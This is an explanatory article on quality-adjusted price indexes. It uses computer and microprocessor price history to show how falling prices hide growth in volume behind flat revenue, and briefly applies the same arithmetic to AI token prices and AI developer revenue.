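# Falling quality-adjusted prices and what revenue shows about the spread of computing and AI

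## What sales revenue leaves out

A quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed amount of performance, rather than of one machine or subscription. Economists and statistical agencies estimate such prices for products that improve quickly, especially computers, because each year's sticker price is for a better product than the last. They need these estimates to work out how much more of a product customers are getting when an industry's sales grow. If a product becomes cheaper and better every year, customers can receive many times more of it while the industry's revenue barely changes. Statisticians have worked on this problem for computers since the 1960s. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), whose largest developers report fast-growing revenue and whose prices for a given level of ability are falling faster than computer prices did.

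Landefeld and Grimm (2000), in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, explain quality adjustment with strawberries. A statistician tracks the price of a given weight of strawberries rather than the price per box, since a box can hold more one month than the next. Similarly, comparing computer prices between two years requires holding computing power fixed, which is hard in practice. Once a quality-adjusted price exists, the arithmetic is easy. It starts from nominal revenue, which is sales in the dollars of the day, with no adjustment for price or quality.

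### Price times quantity

Revenue is a product of two numbers:

revenue = price × quantity

Dividing revenue by price gives the quantity sold. Statisticians do this with a price index, a series that shows how a price changes over time relative to a base date. They call the calculation deflating and the index a deflator.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* gives an example in its December 1985 issue. A seller moves 10 units at $5 in the first year and 11 units at $9 in the second, so revenue nearly doubles, from $50 to $99. The price index for the second year is 9 ÷ 5, or 1.80, and $99 ÷ 1.80 is $55, which is what 11 units would have cost at the old price. Quantity grew 10 percent, and the rest of the increase came from the higher price. Revenue growth overstates quantity growth in this example because the price rose, but understates it for computers because their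 prices fall.

Dividing revenue by a quality-adjusted price gives volume, the amount of performance that sellers delivered. The calculation needs no separate correction for general inflation because revenue and price are both in the same year's dollars.

For growth rates it helps to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. A change in the natural logarithm of a number is a change in log points, and in those units

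growth of volume = growth of revenue − growth of price

Suppose an industry's revenue rises 10 percent a year while the quality-adjusted price of its product falls 25 percent a year. Volume then grows 47 percent a year, because 1.10 ÷ 0.75 is 1.467. Logarithms give the same result: revenue growth of 0.095 log points minus a price change of −0.288 is volume growth of 0.383. Subtracting the percentages themselves would give only 35 percent, and this error grows as the rates get larger.

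Over ten years, revenue grows 2.6-fold while the price falls to about 6 percent of its starting level, so volume grows 46-fold. Someone who followed only the sales figures would see a healthy but unremarkable industry.

The same formula gives the growth in sales volume needed to keep revenue level when the price falls. If the price falls 25 percent, customers have to buy a third more. If it falls to a tenth, they have to buy ten times as much. Flat revenue can therefore accompany very fast growth in use, and if revenue rises while the price falls steeply, purchases have grown by more than enough to offset the lower price.

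### Percentages, multiples and log points

People who write about computer prices mostly quote a percentage fall per year, while those who write about AI prices tend to say how many times cheaper something became. If *f* is the yearly fall as a fraction (0.40 for a 40 percent fall), the product becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times cheaper in a year, and the change in log points is ln(1 − *f*).

| Fall in one year | Times cheaper after one year | Change in log points | Time for the price to halve |
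|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 1.075 | −0.07 | 9.6 years |
| 25 percent | 1.33 | −0.29 | 2.4 years |
| 40 percent | 1.7 | −0.51 | 16 months |
| 71 percent | 3.4 | −1.24 | 7 months |
| 92 percent | 12.5 | −2.53 | 3 months |

Log points and percentages are nearly the same for small changes, but percentages can mislead for large price falls, because a difference of a few points can hide a large difference in how much cheaper the product became. Going from a 7 percent fall to an 11 percent fall hardly matters in a single year, since the product becomes 1.12 times cheaper instead of 1.075 times. Going from 92 to 96 percent, also a difference of four points, makes it 25 times cheaper instead of 12.5 times. Even rounding matters for falls this large. A product that becomes 13 times cheaper has fallen 92.3 percent in price, and rounding that to 92 percent implies that it became only 12.5 times cheaper.

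Unlike percentage changes, log points can also be added across years. Two successive falls of 40 percent add up to −1.02 log points, which is a total fall of 64 percent, not 80 percent.

### Spending, volume and diffusion

Discussions of a growing technology often confuse spending, volume, and diffusion. Spending is what buyers pay, which is the same money sellers count as revenue. Volume is the quantity buyers get, adjusted for quality. Diffusion is the spread of the technology to more users and more uses, and it can stop even while volume rises sharply.

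Suppose a law office with ten lawyers pays $1,000 a month for an AI system to check contracts. The price of a check of a given quality then falls by three quarters. The office keeps its budget and has the system check every contract four times instead of once. Spending is unchanged and the number of checks has quadrupled, but the technology has not spread, because the same ten people use it for the same job.

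Now suppose that the office goes on checking each contract once and pays $250, while three other offices of the same size sign up at $250 each. Total spending is again $1,000 and volume has again quadrupled. This time the number of users has quadrupled as well. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from revenue and price, and the reason is plain once the quantity in the formula has two parts:

revenue = price × number of users × volume per user

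Dividing revenue by price gives only the total quantity sold, which is the number of users times the average quantity each one buys. Separating the number of users from the quantity per user requires a user count from another source, and even a good count would miss new uses of the technology by existing users.

*Computer Processors and Peripherals* (Gordon 1990) tabulates US computer purchases by size of machine. In 1974, American buyers spent $6.2 billion on 8,600 mainframes, the large computers that sold for more than $250,000 each. In 1984, they spent $10.4 billion on 10,700. Annual unit sales rose 24 percent, the average price rose from about $720,000 to $968,000, and total spending rose 67 percent. Prices across the US economy doubled in the same period, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so spending on mainframes did not keep pace with inflation.

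Those numbers make mainframes look like a mature, slightly shrinking business because they leave out how much more work a mainframe did in 1984 than in 1974. The quality-adjusted price index in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* (1986) fell from 291.1 to 68.5 between those years, so a fixed amount of computing cost less than a quarter as much in 1984. Deflating Gordon's spending figures with that index shows that about seven times as much mainframe computing was sold in 1984 as in 1974. The index is only a rough match for those figures, since it covers disk drives, printers and terminals as well as processors, but no plausible adjustment for that would bring a sevenfold rise down to 24 percent.

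The 1.67-fold rise in revenue can be split into price and quantity in two ways, both correct. The price per machine rose 1.34-fold and the number of machines rose 1.24-fold. The price per unit of computing fell to 0.235 of its old level, while the volume of computing rose 7.1-fold. Each pair multiplies to about 1.67, so the unit chosen for the price determines whether "quantity" means machines or computing.

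Mainframe sales are a poor guide to how widely computing spread. In 1984 Americans also spent $7.75 billion on 2.1 million microcomputers, Gordon's class for machines under $20,000. They spent three quarters as much on microcomputers as on mainframes but bought almost 200 times as many. Unit sales are only a crude guide to the number of users, because dozens of people might share one mainframe and many buyers were replacing an older machine. Still, no one could infer so large a difference in unit sales from the two revenue figures.

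### The constant price of computers before 1985

Official US statistics used to treat changes in spending on computers as changes in the quantity bought. Landefeld and Grimm recount that the Bureau of Economic Analysis held its price index for computers at the base value of 100 until December 1985. By Gordon's count, the bureau had by then published accounts on that assumption for more than two decades. A lack of price data probably explains much of this. The bureau took prices for most other equipment from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price indexes, which included none for computers.

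The Bureau of Economic Analysis applied the constant price to businesses' investment in computers. For government purchases, it relied largely on the prices of other office machinery. The bureau knew this was unsatisfactory. Two months before the change, its *Survey of Current Business* (1985) described the need for a proper index as "long recognized".

The old accounts assumed that computer prices were constant, so their "real" series for business purchases of computers was the same as the spending series. Both rose 9.89-fold between 1972 and 1984. Over the same period the new price index fell 14 percent a year, from 408.1 to 68.5, which makes computing about six times cheaper. Multiplying 9.89 by that factor gives roughly 59, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports 58.93 as the growth that the new price index alone would have produced. The constant-price assumption had therefore left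 out five sixths of the 1984 volume, measured against 1972.

The published figure was lower, at 39.36-fold, because the bureau cut its estimate of 1984 spending by $11 billion in the same revision. A few months later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that it had mishandled some categories of imports and exports. It raised the growth rate from 36 to 39 percent a year, or about 52-fold over the twelve years. Any error in revenue causes a proportional error in volume, but these errors changed the estimated growth in volume by about a third at most, while the assumption about price had changed it by a factor of six.

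The revised accounts lowered measured inflation for business equipment as a whole between 1972 and 1984 from 6.9 to 1.7 percent a year, mostly because of the new computer index.

### The same question for AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI, with different units. Developers usually price the use of their models by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Customers who buy tokens are paying for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Analysts hold a model's benchmark score fixed, as statisticians do with a computer's speed and memory. The score is the model's result on a standard set of questions or tasks. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, tracks the price per million tokens that a buyer must pay for a model that reaches a given score.

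Estimates of how fast that kind of price falls differ widely, but none is small. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year, or 80 to 90 percent (1.6 to 2.3 log points).

Revenue, meanwhile, has been growing at a pace with few precedents. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. The number in the title is revenue, and some forecasters use its growth to judge when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as industrialisation did.

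Dividing this revenue by such a fast-falling price would make a steep curve much steeper. It is less clear that someone looking for signs of transformative AI should make this adjustment, at least in full. Some of the extra volume may come from existing users running longer requests, as in the law office. The price may also be for a level of performance that few customers still want. And revenue shows what people are willing to pay, which a count of computations does not.

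## How to measure a price when the product keeps improving

The volume figures for mainframes and business computers all relied on a price index that someone had already built. Building one takes five steps.

1. Define the unit of performance, which means listing the characteristics that buyers pay for. For the microcomputers of 1982–88, Berndt and Griliches (1993), in *Price Indexes for Microcomputers*, used memory, clock speed, hard-disk capacity, the number of floppy drives and expansion slots, the type of processor, portability and brand, among others.
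2. Collect prices and characteristics for individual models at regular dates, with the number of units sold if anyone has counted them. Berndt and Griliches took technical details mainly from magazine reviews, and prices from magazine and newspaper advertisements each June.
3. Choose a method: the average price per unit sold, a matched-model index or a hedonic index.
4. Estimate the price change from one period to the next.
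5. Chain the periods together by multiplying the changes.

The third step causes most of the arguments, because the same data can give very different answers.

### Three indexes from the same data

Suppose five models of computer are on sale at some point over two years, and buyers care only about speed, which a standard test measures as a score.

| Model | Speed score | Price in year 1 | Units sold in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Units sold in year 2 |
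|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $500 | 200 | – | – |
| B | 200 | $1,000 | 500 | $900 | 200 |
| C | 400 | $2,000 | 300 | $1,600 | 100 |
| D | 400 | – | – | $1,000 | 500 |
| E | 800 | – | – | $2,000 | 200 |

In year 1, every model costs $5 per point of speed. In year 2, the new models, D and E, cost $2.50 per point, while the makers of B and C have cut their prices only slightly.

The average price per machine is total revenue divided by the number of machines sold. It was $1,200 in year 1 ($1,200,000 ÷ 1,000) and $1,240 in year 2 ($1,240,000 ÷ 1,000). By this measure, which ignores quality, computers became 3.3 percent more expensive.

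A matched-model index follows the prices of identical products from one period to the next. Quality stays constant because the index compares each machine only with itself. Only B and C are on sale in both years. B's price fell to 0.90 of its old level and C's to 0.80, and the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) is 0.849, a fall of 15.1 percent. But the index leaves out A, D and E, two of which made up most of the second year's sales.

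A hedonic index uses all the models. It comes from a regression of prices on product characteristics, a method that Andrew Court introduced for cars in 1939 and Zvi Griliches revived in 1961, as Pakes (2003) recounts in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*. The simplest version is the time-dummy regression:

log price = constant + β × characteristics + period effect

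The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a better machine within a given year. The period effect is zero in year 1. In year 2 it is the log price of a machine sold that year minus the log price of a machine with the same characteristics sold in year 1. Raising *e* to the power of the period effect gives a price index that equals 1 in year 1.

Statistical software normally does the fitting, but with one characteristic, here the logarithm of speed, the result reduces to a line of arithmetic:

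period effect = change in average log price − β × change in average log speed

The average log price rises by 0.264 between the two years, as the geometric mean price goes from $1,000 to $1,303. The geometric mean speed doubles from 200 to 400, a rise of 0.693 log points. In year 1 price is proportional to speed, so β for that year alone would be 1. In year 2 it would be only 0.58, because E is four times as fast as B but costs 2.2 times as much. The regression uses a single β for both years, which with these data is 0.79, halfway between the two. At that β, doubling the speed raises the log price by 0.546, so the period effect is 0.264 − 0.546 = −0.282. Since *e* to that power is 0.754, the hedonic index falls 24.6 percent.

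Revenue in this market grew 3.3 percent. Deflating that revenue by the average price shows no growth in volume. Deflating it by the matched-model index shows volume growth of 22 percent, and by the hedonic index, 37 percent.

An analyst could also fit a separate regression to each year and compare the predicted prices for the same machine. Pakes prefers this method because buyers may not value speed equally in both years. In the example, the predicted price of a computer with a score of 200 falls from $1,000 to $874, or 12.6 percent, while that of a computer with a score of 400 falls from $2,000 to $1,303, or 34.9 percent. Both figures are correct, because when fast machines become cheaper more quickly than slow ones, the measured fall depends on which machine the analyst holds fixed. The time-dummy regression gives a figure between the two.

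The regression gives model C, with 100 sales, as much weight as model D, with 500. Most customers in year 2 bought the new models, so the average price paid per point of speed fell 44 percent, from $5.00 in year 1 to $2.82. Weighting each model by its revenue would bring a hedonic index closer to what buyers experienced. The weighting hardly changes the matched-model index, which falls 15.2 percent instead of 15.1, because that index still leaves out D and E.

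When the data cover more than two years, the analyst repeats the calculation for each pair of adjacent years and multiplies the resulting price ratios. Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport did this for desktop computers in *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* (1993) and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 19.1 percent in 1990, 9.1 percent in 1991 and 55.6 percent in 1992. Multiplying the ratios gives 0.809 × 0.909 × 0.444 = 0.326, which is an average fall of 31 percent a year. They also estimated a fall of 32 percent a year from a single regression on all four years, with a period effect for each year. This method uses more data but forces β to be the same in every year.

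### How a statistical agency adjusts one replacement

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics builds its producer price index for computers by asking a sample of manufacturers each month for the prices of particular products, rather than by running a time-dummy regression. As long as a product stays the same, this is an ordinary matched-model comparison. But desktop computers change often. *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* (Holdway 2001) reports that the average life of an unchanged model in the sample is about three months.

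When a manufacturer changes a product, the bureau first asks what the improvement cost to make. Often the manufacturer cannot say. For computers, the bureau then estimates the value of the improvement with a hedonic regression and subtracts it from the new price:

price change = (new price − value of improvement) ÷ old price − 1

Holdway gives the example of a $1,500 PC whose maker raises the memory from 32 to 64 megabytes without changing the price. A regression on 685 desktop computers, using prices from manufacturers' websites in June 1999, valued memory at $1.686 per megabyte. The extra 32 megabytes are therefore worth $53.95, and ($1,500 − $53.95) ÷ $1,500 is 0.964. The index records a price fall of 3.6 percent, whereas a direct comparison of the two prices would have shown no change. If the maker had also added a DVD drive, the bureau would have subtracted another $95.46, the drive's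 value in the regression.

Such values go out of date quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* (2011) repeats the exercise with a $1,000 computer that gains 1.5 gigabytes of memory. By then a gigabyte was worth $25.77, so the improvement was worth $38.66 and the quality-adjusted price fell 3.9 percent. At the 1999 value, the same memory would have been worth about $2,590, making the adjusted price negative.

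Without a hedonic model, the bureau would have assumed that the altered computer's price changed by the same percentage as the average for the other items in the index. This has the same effect as leaving the replacement out, as a matched-model index does.

Pakes criticises this use of regression because it relies on individual coefficients. Expensive PCs tend to have more memory, faster processors and larger disks, so a regression can predict the price of a whole machine fairly well while attributing that price to its parts almost arbitrarily. When he imitated the bureau's procedure for consumer prices with coefficients from his own best-fitting regressions, the resulting indexes ranged from plus to minus a thousand percent or more. The bureau avoids such results by restricting the form of its regressions and setting a coefficient to zero if it has the wrong sign. These restrictions make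 individual adjustments look sensible, but they do not give a sounder basis for attributing the price to each part.

### When the choice of method matters

Berndt and colleagues compared the methods on 1,883 observations of PCs on sale in the United States between 1989 and 1992. They report that the average price across models, unweighted by sales, fell about 11 percent a year, although the averages they print, $4,616 and $3,378, imply closer to 10 percent. Their matched-model index fell about 20 percent a year, and their hedonic indexes fell about 30 percent. Over the three years, these measures show prices falling by factors of 1.4, 1.9 and about 2.8, respectively.

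The matched-model figure was based on few models. Berndt and colleagues counted a model as matched only if its characteristics were identical in both years. That left 18 matches between 1989 and 1990, 185 between 1990 and 1991, and 14 between 1991 and 1992, when 630 models were on sale. Prices fell most steeply in that last period, which had the fewest matches.

A few years later the gap between matched-model and hedonic indexes had almost vanished. In *Constructing Price and Quantity Indexes for High Technology Goods*, Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms (2000) followed about 1,400 desktop models from quarter to quarter. Their matched-model index fell 30.6 percent a year between the end of 1994 and the end of 1998. The hedonic index from the same data fell 31.0 percent a year, according to Landefeld and Grimm. For notebooks the figures were 24.6 and 26.3 percent.

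Average prices were again a poor guide. The average desktop in Aizcorbe and colleagues' data cost $1,946 at the start of 1993 and $2,250 at the end of 1996, a rise of 16 percent, while the matched-model index fell from 100 to 37.8. Average prices work well enough only for products that hardly improve. *Differences in Hedonic and Matched-Model Price Indexes* (Aizcorbe and Pho, 2005) examined more than 60 kinds of consumer electronics and gave floppy disks as a typical case of an index that fell because average prices fell. In nearly all the other categories, the decline reflected better quality.

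The matched-model index did so badly in one study and so well in the other because it works only if sellers reprice old products when better ones arrive. The index never compares a new model with an old one, so it captures an improvement only when the new model forces down the prices of its rivals. According to Aizcorbe and colleagues, competition must bid down the prices of existing models almost at once, until they offer the same value for money as the new ones.

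The invented market shows both cases. Suppose the makers of B and C had cut their prices to $500 and $1,000, so that every machine in year 2 cost $2.50 per point of speed, and that unit sales were the same as before.

| Index | B and C cost $900 and $1,600 | B and C cost $500 and $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per unit sold | +3.3 percent | −8.3 percent |
| Matched-model | −15.1 percent | −50 percent |
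| Hedonic | −24.6 percent | −50 percent |

If the prices of B and C adjust fully to match D and E, they already reflect the newcomers, and leaving D and E out doesn't distort the index. If B and C had stayed at $1,000 and $2,000 until their makers withdrew them, the matched-model index would have shown no change, even though the newcomers halved the price of speed.

In 1992, the prices of older PC models do not seem to have fallen enough to match the value offered by new ones. In Berndt and colleagues' regression for desktops that year, which holds brand and measured characteristics constant, models that had been on the market for one year had list prices 22 percent above those of new models, and two-year-old models were 41 percent above. Some of the older models may have had advantages that the data left out, such as a better warranty or more compatible software. But an index built on the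 price changes of such models was likely to understate the fall in quality-adjusted prices.

Pakes adds that shops stop selling the models that have lost the most value, so a matched-model index leaves out the steepest price falls. In his annual data on PCs from 1995 to 1999, only about 15 percent of models were still on sale a year later. His hedonic indexes fell 16 to 18 percent a year on average, while the matched-model indexes barely changed. The problem was worst in 1998, when machines with Intel's new Pentium II processor drove 92 percent of the previous year's models off the market. Many of the remaining models were early Pentium II machines, whose prices had gone up.

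The matched-model index of Aizcorbe and colleagues fell 28 percent a year between early 1995 and early 1998, so two studies of the same market in overlapping years got opposite results from the same method. Much of the difference probably comes from how often they observed prices. A model sold for nine months may have three price cuts that appear in quarterly data but not in yearly data. Turnover also matters less over a shorter interval. In an average quarter, desktops new to the market brought in 9 percent of revenue, and those about to leave it brought in 3 percent. But frequency can't explain the whole difference, because Pakes's hedonic index also fell much more slowly than that of Aizcorbe and colleagues. The two studies used different price sources. Pakes relied largely on computer magazines, while Aizcorbe and colleagues used a market research firm's estimates of average selling prices.

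The two methods give similar results when few models enter or leave the market. If exactly the same models are on sale in both periods, their average characteristics cannot change, so the term with β drops out of the formula for the period effect. This leaves the average change in log price, which is the matched-model index. Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms (2003) prove this in *When Do Matched-Model and Hedonic Techniques Yield Similar Price Measures?* and illustrate it with Intel's desktop processors from 1993 to 1999. In the five quarters when no chip entered or left the market, the two indexes were identical. Over the whole period, they fell 18.0 and 18.2 percent a quarter.

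That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two indexes built mostly from the same matched prices will agree whether or not sellers fully reprice their old products. If a maker keeps each model's price steady and then replaces the model with a better one at the same price, even monthly data contain no price cut. An analyst who has only matched prices should check whether existing products become cheaper when better ones appear. If they do not, the index needs a direct comparison between old and new products.

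### Signs of a bad index

A hedonic index can adjust only for the characteristics in the data. If new models are also better in ways that nobody recorded, the index counts their extra price as inflation and falls too slowly. Berndt and Griliches devised a test for this that adds each model's launch year to the regression. If the recorded characteristics cover what buyers pay for, the launch year should explain almost nothing more about the price.

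A newer approach uses the regression's errors. A product that sells for more than its recorded characteristics predict probably has an unrecorded feature that buyers value. In *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) estimate these errors with one regression and include them in a second that explains price changes. They repeat both regressions for every period because the value of an unrecorded feature can change. The indexes they built from retail sales data, for goods from memory cards to work boots, rose 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points a year less than a traditional matched-model index. For food, they had only abbreviated product descriptions, so they used neural networks to predict prices from the text.

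Unstable coefficients are a poor reason to reject a price index. The coefficients in Pakes's regressions changed size and even sign from year to year, which he argues is to be expected because each new generation of chips changes what sellers can charge for the old one. The important test is whether the index itself changes when the analyst makes a different reasonable choice. The average annual change in Pakes's index stayed between 15.6 and 17.6 percent whichever set of characteristics he used. Berndt and colleagues' statistical tests rejected the assumption of constant coefficients for desktops, yet imposing it gave nearly the same price fall as relaxing it. Changing which year's quality they held fixed made much more difference. Prices fell 36.6 percent a year for a desktop of average 1989 quality, and 25.6 percent a year when they updated the quality each year.

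List prices can mislead if few people pay them. Berndt and colleagues had only list prices, and two of them had found earlier that shops often charged 35 percent less. A constant percentage discount doesn't distort the measured rate of decline, because list and actual prices fall at the same rate, but a changing discount does. If a PC with a list price of $1,000 sells for $650 everywhere, and its maker then cuts the list price to $650, an index of list prices falls 35 percent even though customers still pay $650.

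In 1992, IBM, Compaq and other leading brands cut their list prices to compete with cheaper rivals. In the regressions, IBM's premium over minor brands for a desktop with the same measured characteristics fell from 66 percent in 1991 to 2 percent in 1992. Part of that year's fall of more than 50 percent in the desktop indexes may therefore reflect list prices falling to what people were already paying. Berndt and colleagues also note that discounts may have grown over the period as competition increased, which would make the indexes understate the fall in prices. They could not tell which effect was larger.

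The performance measure may be wrong. PC buyers of the 1990s commonly judged a processor by its clock speed in megahertz. Holdway warns that one processor could far outperform another with the same rating, because newer designs completed more instructions per cycle. An index that held megahertz constant would have left out that improvement and fallen too slowly.

The opposite error is to count an improvement that does users little good. Feenstra and Knittel, in *Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, suggest that conventional hedonic methods may overstate how fast PC prices fell, because changes in software affect how efficient a computer is. If a new word processor needs twice as much memory as the old one, its user gains little from a PC with twice the memory, but a hedonic regression still counts the extra memory at its full market price.

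## How fast computers and chips became cheaper

Published estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper vary more widely than the commonly cited 20 to 30 percent a year. Even that range covers anything from a ninefold to a 35-fold fall in price over ten years. Landefeld and Grimm collected the main estimates in 2000, when economists were arguing over whether hedonic indexes had exaggerated American growth. For mainframes, they list work by Gregory Chow, Jack Triplett, David Cartwright, Robert Gordon, and Rosanne Cole and colleagues. For PCs, they list several studies by Ernst Berndt with different co-authors, including Neal Rappaport, and others by Jeremy Cohen, Paul Chwelos, and Randy Nelson and colleagues.

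| Study | Product | Years | Fall per year (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplett | Mainframes | 1953–72 | 27 |
| Gordon | Mainframes | 1951–84 | 22 |
| Chow | Mainframes | 1960–65 | 21 |
| Cole and colleagues | Mainframes | 1972–84 | 19 |
| Cartwright | Mainframes | 1972–84 | 14 |
| Berndt and Rappaport | PCs | 1976–83 | 18 |
| Berndt and Rappaport | PCs | 1983–89 | 18 |
| Cohen | PCs | 1982–87 | 25 to 27 |
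| Berndt and Griliches | PCs | 1982–89 | 23 to 25 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Desktops | 1984–91 | 18 to 25 |
| Berndt and colleagues | Desktops | 1989–92 | 31 to 32 |
| Berndt and colleagues | Portables | 1989–92 | 23 to 24 |
| Berndt and Rappaport | PCs | 1989–94 | 32 |
| Chwelos | Laptops | 1990–98 | 40 |
| Chwelos | Desktops | 1992–98 | 32 to 35 |
| Aizcorbe and colleagues | Desktops | 1994–98 | 31 |
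| Aizcorbe and colleagues | Notebooks | 1994–98 | 26 |
| Berndt and Rappaport | PCs | 1994–99 | 39 |

The summary describes most of the mainframe studies and the PCs of the 1980s fairly well, but it understates the decline for desktops after 1989, whose prices fell by more than 30 percent a year in every study. At the slowest rate, 14 percent a year, a product becomes 4.5 times cheaper in a decade, and at the fastest, 40 percent, it becomes 165 times cheaper.

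One entry reports a log change as a percentage. Gordon's index for mainframes and minicomputers falls from 133,666 in 1951 to 100 in 1984, so computing that cost $100 in 1984 would have cost $133,666 in 1951, when the first commercial computer, the UNIVAC I, was new. The index changed by −0.218 log points a year, which Gordon reports as 21.8 percent and Landefeld and Grimm round to 22. The actual fall was 19.6 percent a year. *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices* (Gordon 1987), an earlier version of the work, shows the index falling from 147,692 to 100 and reports the rate as an ordinary percentage, 19.8 percent a year. The two versions therefore differ by about 0.2 points a year, rather than the two points their reported rates suggest.

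### The first official index

Cartwright's 14 percent, the slowest fall in the table, is how fast prices fell in the index that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adopted in December 1985. BEA built the index with IBM, then the dominant maker of mainframes. Cole and colleagues used regressions to relate the prices of computers and peripherals of different types and ages to their characteristics. Landefeld and Grimm say the aim was to approximate the price of a unit of computing power.

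Cole and colleagues also calculated a matched-model index from the same machines, and Gordon takes the comparison as proof that such an index does not work for early computers. When a better machine came out, mainframe makers might discount an old model without changing its list price, or leave the price unchanged and let sales dwindle. Customers also took time to switch because they had to retrain staff and sometimes wait for delivery. For these reasons Cole and colleagues, like Gordon, preferred using only the price at which each model was first sold.

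The official index probably fell more slowly than the others because it included printers, disk drives and terminals as well as processors. BEA's first index also left out minicomputers and PCs, and by Gordon's count mainframes' share of American spending on computers fell from 97 percent in 1969 to 46 percent in 1984. The omission may not have distorted the index's rate of decline much in those years. In a 1987 paper, Gordon estimated that PC processor prices fell 20 to 25 percent a year between 1982 and 1986, about as fast as mainframe processor prices had fallen between 1977 and 1984.

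At first the index went back only to 1969, and BEA continued to assume a constant price for earlier years in the national accounts. BEA later extended the index back to 1959.

Readers of the accounts could still badly misjudge the fall in computer prices by looking at a broader category. BEA's computer index fell 13.1 percent a year between 1969 and 1982, according to Gordon, but the official deflator for office, computing and accounting machinery fell only 3.5 percent a year. Between 1957 and 1971, computer prices fell 29 percent and the prices of other office machinery rose 8 percent, yet the deflator for the two together rose 157 percent.

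The cause was BEA's practice of valuing every year's purchases at 1982 prices. Suppose that offices in 1957 buy only typewriters, whose price index is 60 (with 1982 as 100). By 1971 the typewriter index is 65, and offices spend half their money on computers, whose index is 400 because they are four times as expensive as in 1982. Each $100 of spending in 1971 then buys $50 ÷ 0.65 + $50 ÷ 4.00, or $89.42, of equipment at 1982 prices. The deflator is therefore 100 ÷ 89.42 × 100, or 111.8. It has risen 86 percent from 60 because offices moved their spending to a product with a high price relative to 1982, even though typewriter prices rose only 8 percent and computer prices fell.

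BEA ended this distortion in 1995 by adopting chain-type indexes, which compare each year with the next using weights from both years. Landefeld and Grimm report that the change cut measured US growth between 1991 and 1995 by half a percentage point a year, and that falling computer prices accounted for about three fifths of the cut.

### The official record since 1978

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)* has a value for every year from 1978 to 2025. The rates below are calculated from those values.

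| Period | Average fall per year (percent) | Times cheaper over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–95 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| 1995–2000 | 26 | 4.4 |
| 2000–10 | 14 | 4.6 |
| 2010–17 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2017–25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1978–2025 | 12 | 421 |

In the official index, computer prices fell by 20 percent or more in only seven of 47 years (1980, 1995 to 1999, and 2001), and never by as much as 30 percent. The usual summary, that prices fell 20 to 30 percent a year, therefore fits only the late 1990s. Since 2017 the index has stayed between 95 and 101. Over the whole series, which runs to 2025, computers became 421 times cheaper. Steady falls of 20 percent a year would have made them about 36,000 times cheaper, and falls of 30 percent a year would have made them 19 million times cheaper.

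The rate an analyst should use therefore depends on the product and the years. Even official indexes for the same period differ by product. In 1995–99, BEA's index for business investment in PCs fell 33.3 percent a year, while its index for computers and peripherals together fell 24.2 percent. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports that producer prices for desktops and laptops were still falling by 10 to 20 percent in most of the years just before he wrote. Prices for all final sales of computers fell much more slowly in 2010–17, by 5 percent a year.

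The series does not show whether the slowdown after 2010 occurred because progress in computer hardware slowed or because the statisticians missed more of it. Economists have examined this question most closely for microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions.

### Chip prices before 2004

Chip prices fell for so long partly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. Chipmakers print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, and each new generation of equipment cut the width of the smallest feature by 30 percent. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, a transistor then took up about half as much silicon. The cost of processing a given area rose only slowly, because the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, so the cost of making a transistor roughly halved with each generation. Flamm calculates that this cost falls 21 percent a year when generations arrive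 every three years, as they did until the mid-1990s, and almost 30 percent a year when they arrive every two. He treats these rates as the minimum decline in quality-adjusted costs, since smaller transistors were also faster and used less power.

Measured chip prices fell faster when the index covered the microprocessors used in computers. Bruce Grimm, a BEA economist, built a quality-adjusted index for these chips. *An Alternative Methodology* (Holdway 2001) reports that it fell 35.3 percent a year from 1984 to 1996, although Grimm extrapolated the last two years. The official producer price index for microprocessors fell 2.9 percent a year over the same period. Over those twelve years, the price of a given processor fell by a factor of 186 according to Grimm's index, compared with 1.4 according to the official one.

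The official index was wrong because many makers of computer processors had not responded to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Its sample therefore consisted mostly of small producers and embedded processors, the simple chips inside phones, cars and printers. Embedded processors made up about 98 percent of units but less than a fifth of revenue, and their designs changed slowly. In January 1997 BLS began to take computer-processor prices from trade publications instead. Flamm calculated that the official index fell almost 50 percent a year from the end of 1999 to the end of 2004.

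Prices fell fastest in the second half of the 1990s. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, estimates that Intel's microprocessors became 24.5 percent cheaper per quarter between 1993 and 1999, or 68 percent a year. An index she built with Corrado and Doms, covering only Intel's desktop processors, fell about 18 percent a quarter over those years, or 55 percent a year. Some of the decline came from Intel's shrinking profit margins, and Aizcorbe estimates that prices would have fallen about 21 percent a quarter without that change. Even a perfectly measured price can therefore fall faster than the cost of production for some years, but only until the margin is gone.

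### The dispute over Intel's prices

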